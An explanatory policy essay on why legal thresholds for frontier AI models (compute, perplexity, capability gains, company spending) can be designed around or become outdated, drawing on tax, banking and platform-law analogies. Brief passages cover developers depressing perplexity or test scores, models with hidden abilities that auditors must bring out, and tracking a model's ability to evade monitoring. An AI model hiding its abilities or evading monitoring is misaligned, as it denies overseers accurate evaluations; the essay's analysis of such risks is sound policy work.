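On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The models below 10^26 FLOP are not frontier models under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, unless those states' laws count something that Anthropic left out. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but it does not have to publish transparency reports on the models below it.

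McCandlish attributed the low figures to better algorithms, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay under the threshold. A legal definition can therefore fail because makers design around it or because ordinary progress makes it outdated, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### A standard in place of a number

A law could drop its thresholds and require reasonable care from anyone who develops a model that could cause serious harm. Developers would then gain nothing by keeping a model just below a threshold.

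Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that a rule is better than a standard when the same question comes up often. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is defined before anyone drives. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is mostly defined afterwards, when a court decides a case. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the answers in advance. Standards take more work to use because every driver has to guess the answer and every court has to work it out.

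Questions about frontier models do not come up often. Kumar and Manning forecast that in a typical year to 2028, developers will release about 15 models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Suppose a detailed rule costs 100 units more to write than a standard and saves 4 units each time someone applies it. With 15 models a year, the rule saves 60 units annually and recovers its extra cost in the second year. But if officials have to rewrite it every year, they spend an extra 100 units a year to save 60.

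Kaplow's calculation treats the number of cases as fixed. David Weisbach objected in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a rule that gets a rare transaction wrong will soon make that transaction common, as happened with the 364-day credit line. Officials then add another rule for that transaction, and the supposedly simple code gets longer.

A standard creates uncertainty. A developer would have to judge whether a planned model "could cause serious harm" before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and a cautious small company might give up a harmless project that a bolder large one would pursue. Vague wording also makes it hard for outsiders to see violations, as with New York City's hiring law.

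### Anti-avoidance clauses

Many tax systems keep their numerical thresholds and add a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials disregard an arrangement that fits the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. In theory, honest taxpayers can still rely on the numbers.

Canada has had such a rule since 1988. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), a bank had bought $120 million of trailers and leased them back to the seller through another company, which let the bank deduct the trailers' falling value from its taxable income. Canada's Supreme Court let the deduction stand, holding that officials must show a clear abuse of the law and that the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt. In 2024 Parliament strengthened the rule so that saving tax need only be one of an arrangement's main purposes, and added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax benefit. Until then, a company that lost under the rule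 mostly paid the tax it would have owed anyway, plus interest, so trying an aggressive scheme carried little financial risk.

Australia's rule had a different weakness, because it compares the tax a company paid with the tax it would have paid without the scheme. Some companies argued that they would not have done the deal without the tax saving, so they had saved nothing, and courts sometimes agreed. Parliament excluded that argument in 2013. A regulator that accused an AI developer of stopping short of a threshold would face the same difficulty, because it would have to say what model the developer would otherwise have trained.

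An anti-avoidance clause would work best against changes that have no purpose other than avoidance, like Ford's disposable seats. A developer that trained four overlapping models and hid them behind a router might struggle to give a commercial reason, but one that distilled a small model from a large one could truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run. The clause would not affect the Claude models below 10^26, because they did not involve avoidance.

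Narrower clauses are more predictable. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the Act's user thresholds. Apple told the European Commission that Safari was three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one, citing Apple's advertising, which presented Safari as the same on every device. A similar clause in an AI law could cover sister companies that share a training run, a gap that New York and Illinois have closed but California has not.

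### Several features and the power to designate

A definition that uses several features is harder to design around if changing one of them is not enough to change a product's category. American officials moved toward this approach when they added density to the limits on chips and when they required light trucks to pass every remaining off-road test. But each added feature must be measured, and makers can look for gaps between the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

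Lawmakers cannot list every dangerous combination in advance, so some let officials designate a product that falls below the legal threshold. The Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission this power, and the Commission used it on the iPad's operating system in April 2024. The system had slightly too few end users to meet the Act's threshold, but eleven times the required number of business users. The investigation took almost eight months. Many AI models are surpassed by their maker's next model sooner than that, so a designation might arrive after customers had already moved on.

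American experience with financial companies is less encouraging. The Dodd–Frank Act let a council of regulators designate nonbank companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the council designated four. MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled its designation in 2016, partly because the council had not weighed the costs. GE Capital sold more than half of its assets and persuaded the council to release it, which was arguably the law's purpose. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other two, so no companies remained designated, although the council still had the power to designate them.

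Designation is therefore useful as a threat against a conspicuous product just below a threshold, but it's a poor way to cover a whole class of models because officials have to justify each designation separately. Companies that want certainty may also dislike a power whose use they can't predict, though they can reduce the risk by asking the regulator first.

### Duties that rise gradually

A duty that increases gradually with the model's size removes the sudden jump in obligations at a threshold, and with it most of the reward for staying just below. Fees, the length of outside testing before release, and the frequency of reports can all be scaled this way, though some other duties can't.

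A law might require ten days of testing for each doubling of training compute above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need 10 days of testing, and one trained with 10^26 would need about 43. Cutting a training run from 1.01 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which now avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk, would save roughly seven hours of testing, too little to justify redesigning a model.

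However, a gradual duty makes accurate measurement matter for every model. Under a single threshold, a developer at 5 × 10^25 has nothing to gain from a low estimate. Under the gradual rule, an estimate 30 percent too low, within the EU's current tolerance, saves about five days of testing wherever the model falls on the scale. Officials would have to audit many developers' records instead of a few near the line. A developer could also still reduce its counted operations with more efficient methods, and would have some reason to do so whatever the model's size.

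### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating a company once it spends enough on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, regardless of how much compute went into any particular model. Many of the risks that concern them come from how a company works, including how well it protects its research secrets and what it does with unreleased models. A company-wide duty would also still apply if the company switched from large training runs to reinforcement learning, or from one model to twenty.

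Rules for companies create notches too. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more companies with 49 employees than expected, and estimated that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Later work by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues suggests that much of this cluster comes from companies under-reporting their employees. Research spending could be easier to misreport than headcount, because a company has some freedom to classify the same salaries as research, customer support or general overheads.

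Research tax credits already provide one safeguard in countries that have them, because a company must report high research spending to claim a large credit. It could not easily report $1.2 billion to the tax office and $900 million to the AI regulator. The check is imperfect, since only part of the spending may concern AI.

The more obvious response is for a company to move its laboratory into a separate business, or share a project with a partner so that each spends less than the limit. Rules that count a whole corporate group together, like the one for American banks at $10 billion, address the simplest version of this, but they are less effective against independent companies that cooperate by contract. Splitting is also expensive. The company has to divide its investors, staff and computers, and a laboratory without its parent's money may not be able to afford the next model.

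A spending test also misclassifies some companies. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software without building anything like a general-purpose model, while an efficient newcomer might build a very capable one for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company test may need to be combined with a test of what the company makes, as revenue and compute already are in the American state laws.

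Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest another company-wide measure. They want to limit how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable, and expect companies to relabel their work to get around the limit. They would therefore start from the simplest possible definition, which counts everything a company does, and then exempt some safety research and product work. They consider wrongly counting harmless work a smaller mistake than leaving out work that speeds up AI. If the exemptions prove too hard to police, officials can remove them and return to the simpler definition. That gives companies a reason not to abuse the exemptions, although a few dishonest companies could cause all of them to lose the exemptions.

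### Moving the line

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, so most proposals include a way to update it. It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down.

Officials will have to raise the compute threshold if they want to keep their workload steady, and lower it if they want to keep covering models of a given ability. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with more new ones each year than the year before. Meanwhile, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP would match one that had needed 10^26 three years earlier.

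Anthropic has taken the second view. It supported a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when California was writing SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors, so the recommendation is not entirely against Anthropic's interests. However, the revenue test in the state laws would exempt many of those competitors from the heavier duties.

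Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, staying at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year in the median forecast, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. But a developer could not be sure in advance where the threshold would be. If the largest run so far took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a planned model of 2 × 10^25 would be covered. If a rival then finished a run of 3 × 10^26, the same model would be exempt, although it would be just as dangerous. The threshold would also depend on figures most companies keep secret.

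American banking shows what can go wrong when legislators raise a threshold. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which stricter federal rules automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those rules to banks with at least $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose lighter requirements for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank was among those who had asked Congress for a higher threshold. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and failed in March 2023.

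The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, looked at a rule that makes banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Under the earlier regime, the full version would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank, which would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. That would have given officials a clear reason to step in, but it is much less certain that the old rules would have saved the bank. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in a single day, and supervisors had already found serious problems without forcing the bank to fix them quickly.

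The asset threshold for banks moved because a bank with $60 billion in assets is not much like one with $2 trillion, a reason many people found sensible at the time. Legislators who update an AI threshold will hear similar arguments, mostly from the companies closest to it. Requiring the evidence for each change to be published would help a little, as would giving the power to change the threshold to an agency that has to justify its decisions in court.

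### Measuring what the model can do

A capability trigger avoids the question of how much compute is too much by testing the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested building one on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In its logarithmic form, the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Better predictions give a lower score. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

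Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a shared limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. On a measure of how well models predict the next token, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 percent to 45 percent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

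Unlike a compute threshold, the score depends on the result of pre-training, whatever method produced it. A developer that reaches the same score with a tenth of the operations is still covered. The pace of change makes this attractive. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

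In a post on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

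Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that the score is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

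| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that perplexity indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the riskier method. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Like the Japanese weight standard, the limit would encourage something lawmakers would rather avoid. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports another of Anthropic's warnings, that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

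### How hard perplexity is to game

Kaplan says a developer could worsen its score with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but an unusual training objective, or a dataset that damages prediction in a way that is hard to undo, might be impossible to distinguish from an honest design choice.

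Even honest companies get different scores for the same ability, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage with the same total error of 90 units, a model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 130 scores 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would treat Anthropic's models as more advanced than they are. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could also build a shared test set fairly easily, though it would have to keep the set secret from companies that might train on it.

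Their larger worry is that companies would accumulate improved methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed or someone broke it. They support the limit anyway, as one of several measures. Companies would also need auditors who can read their training code and data, and who can briefly train a model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among openly published reasoning models whose underlying perplexity stayed the same, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true at the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training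 would probably put more effort into everything else.

Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A finished model is harder to disguise than a half-trained one, because customers will complain if it performs as badly for them as it did in the tests. A model that the company uses only internally has no customers to complain, so Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the companies.

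Tests of finished models again raise the problem of measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The companies' own policies have depended on capability triggers for years. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to find that a model lacked an ability suggests that developers should not be the only ones testing their models.

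### What "much stronger" means

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a trigger based on the difference between models. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to test the model.

Someone would have to define "much stronger". Suppose the wait applied to any model that scored at least 5 points above its predecessor on the capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 in Kaplan's data, so only 3.7 Sonnet, with a gain of 7, would have had to wait. If Anthropic had also finished a version at 136, the gains would have been 3, 3 and 4, and no model would have had to wait. This resembles the stream of updates that each fall short of a "substantial" modification under California's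 law.

The rule could instead compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small steps would add up. Claude 3.6, which scores 3 points above Claude 3.5, would avoid the wait, but the version that scores 136 would trigger it because it is 6 points above Claude 3.5. A company could still try to lower a model's test score, or use an unfinished version for research before the wait began. The rule would also have to define what counts as helping to build the next model. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code is using it to build the next one, if only slightly, and AI now writes much of that code.

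A wait delays a company but does not forbid the model, so companies have less incentive to stay just under the threshold than they would with a ban. In a close race, though, 90 days may matter a great deal.

### Keeping a crude line as a filter

None of these remedies rates well on every criterion. The ratings in the table are rough and are based on the assumption that officials have the staff to enforce the law.

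| Remedy | Predictability | Cost of checking | Ease of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | High | Low | Easy with efficient methods |
| Broad standard | Low | High | Hard |
| Anti-avoidance clause | High for most models, low near the line | High, but only in disputed cases | Hard if the change has no other use |
| Designation below the line | Fairly high | High for each model | Hard for conspicuous models |
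| Gradual duty | High | Moderate, for every model | Possible, but with little to gain |
| Company spending or revenue | Fairly high | Low | Hard if the law counts whole groups |
| Regularly updated line | Moderate | Low | Easy until the next update |
| Perplexity limit | Fairly high, with a shared test | Moderate to high | Easy without auditors |
| Tests of finished models | Low before training | High | Hard for models on sale, easier for internal ones |

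The crude compute threshold scores worst in the last column and best in the first two, and those advantages are hard to replace. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* stresses that a developer can estimate compute before training begins and that others can verify it afterwards. A capability test can show that a model is dangerous only once the model exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it or used it internally. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small companies without requiring tests of their models.

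The article therefore recommends using the threshold to select models for closer examination. A law might require every developer above 10^25 FLOP to report its compute and run a standard set of tests, and reserve audits and security requirements for models that score well. Developers would have little reason to stay below the threshold because the initial requirements are light, and the further requirements depend on capability, which customers also pay for.

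However, if the initial filter is set at 10^26 and a dangerous model needs only 4 × 10^25, nobody will run the tests that would have revealed the danger. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, although he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. Setting the filter too low means a few weeks of paperwork for some harmless developers, so it should probably sit well below the models that worry legislators and move down as training becomes more efficient.
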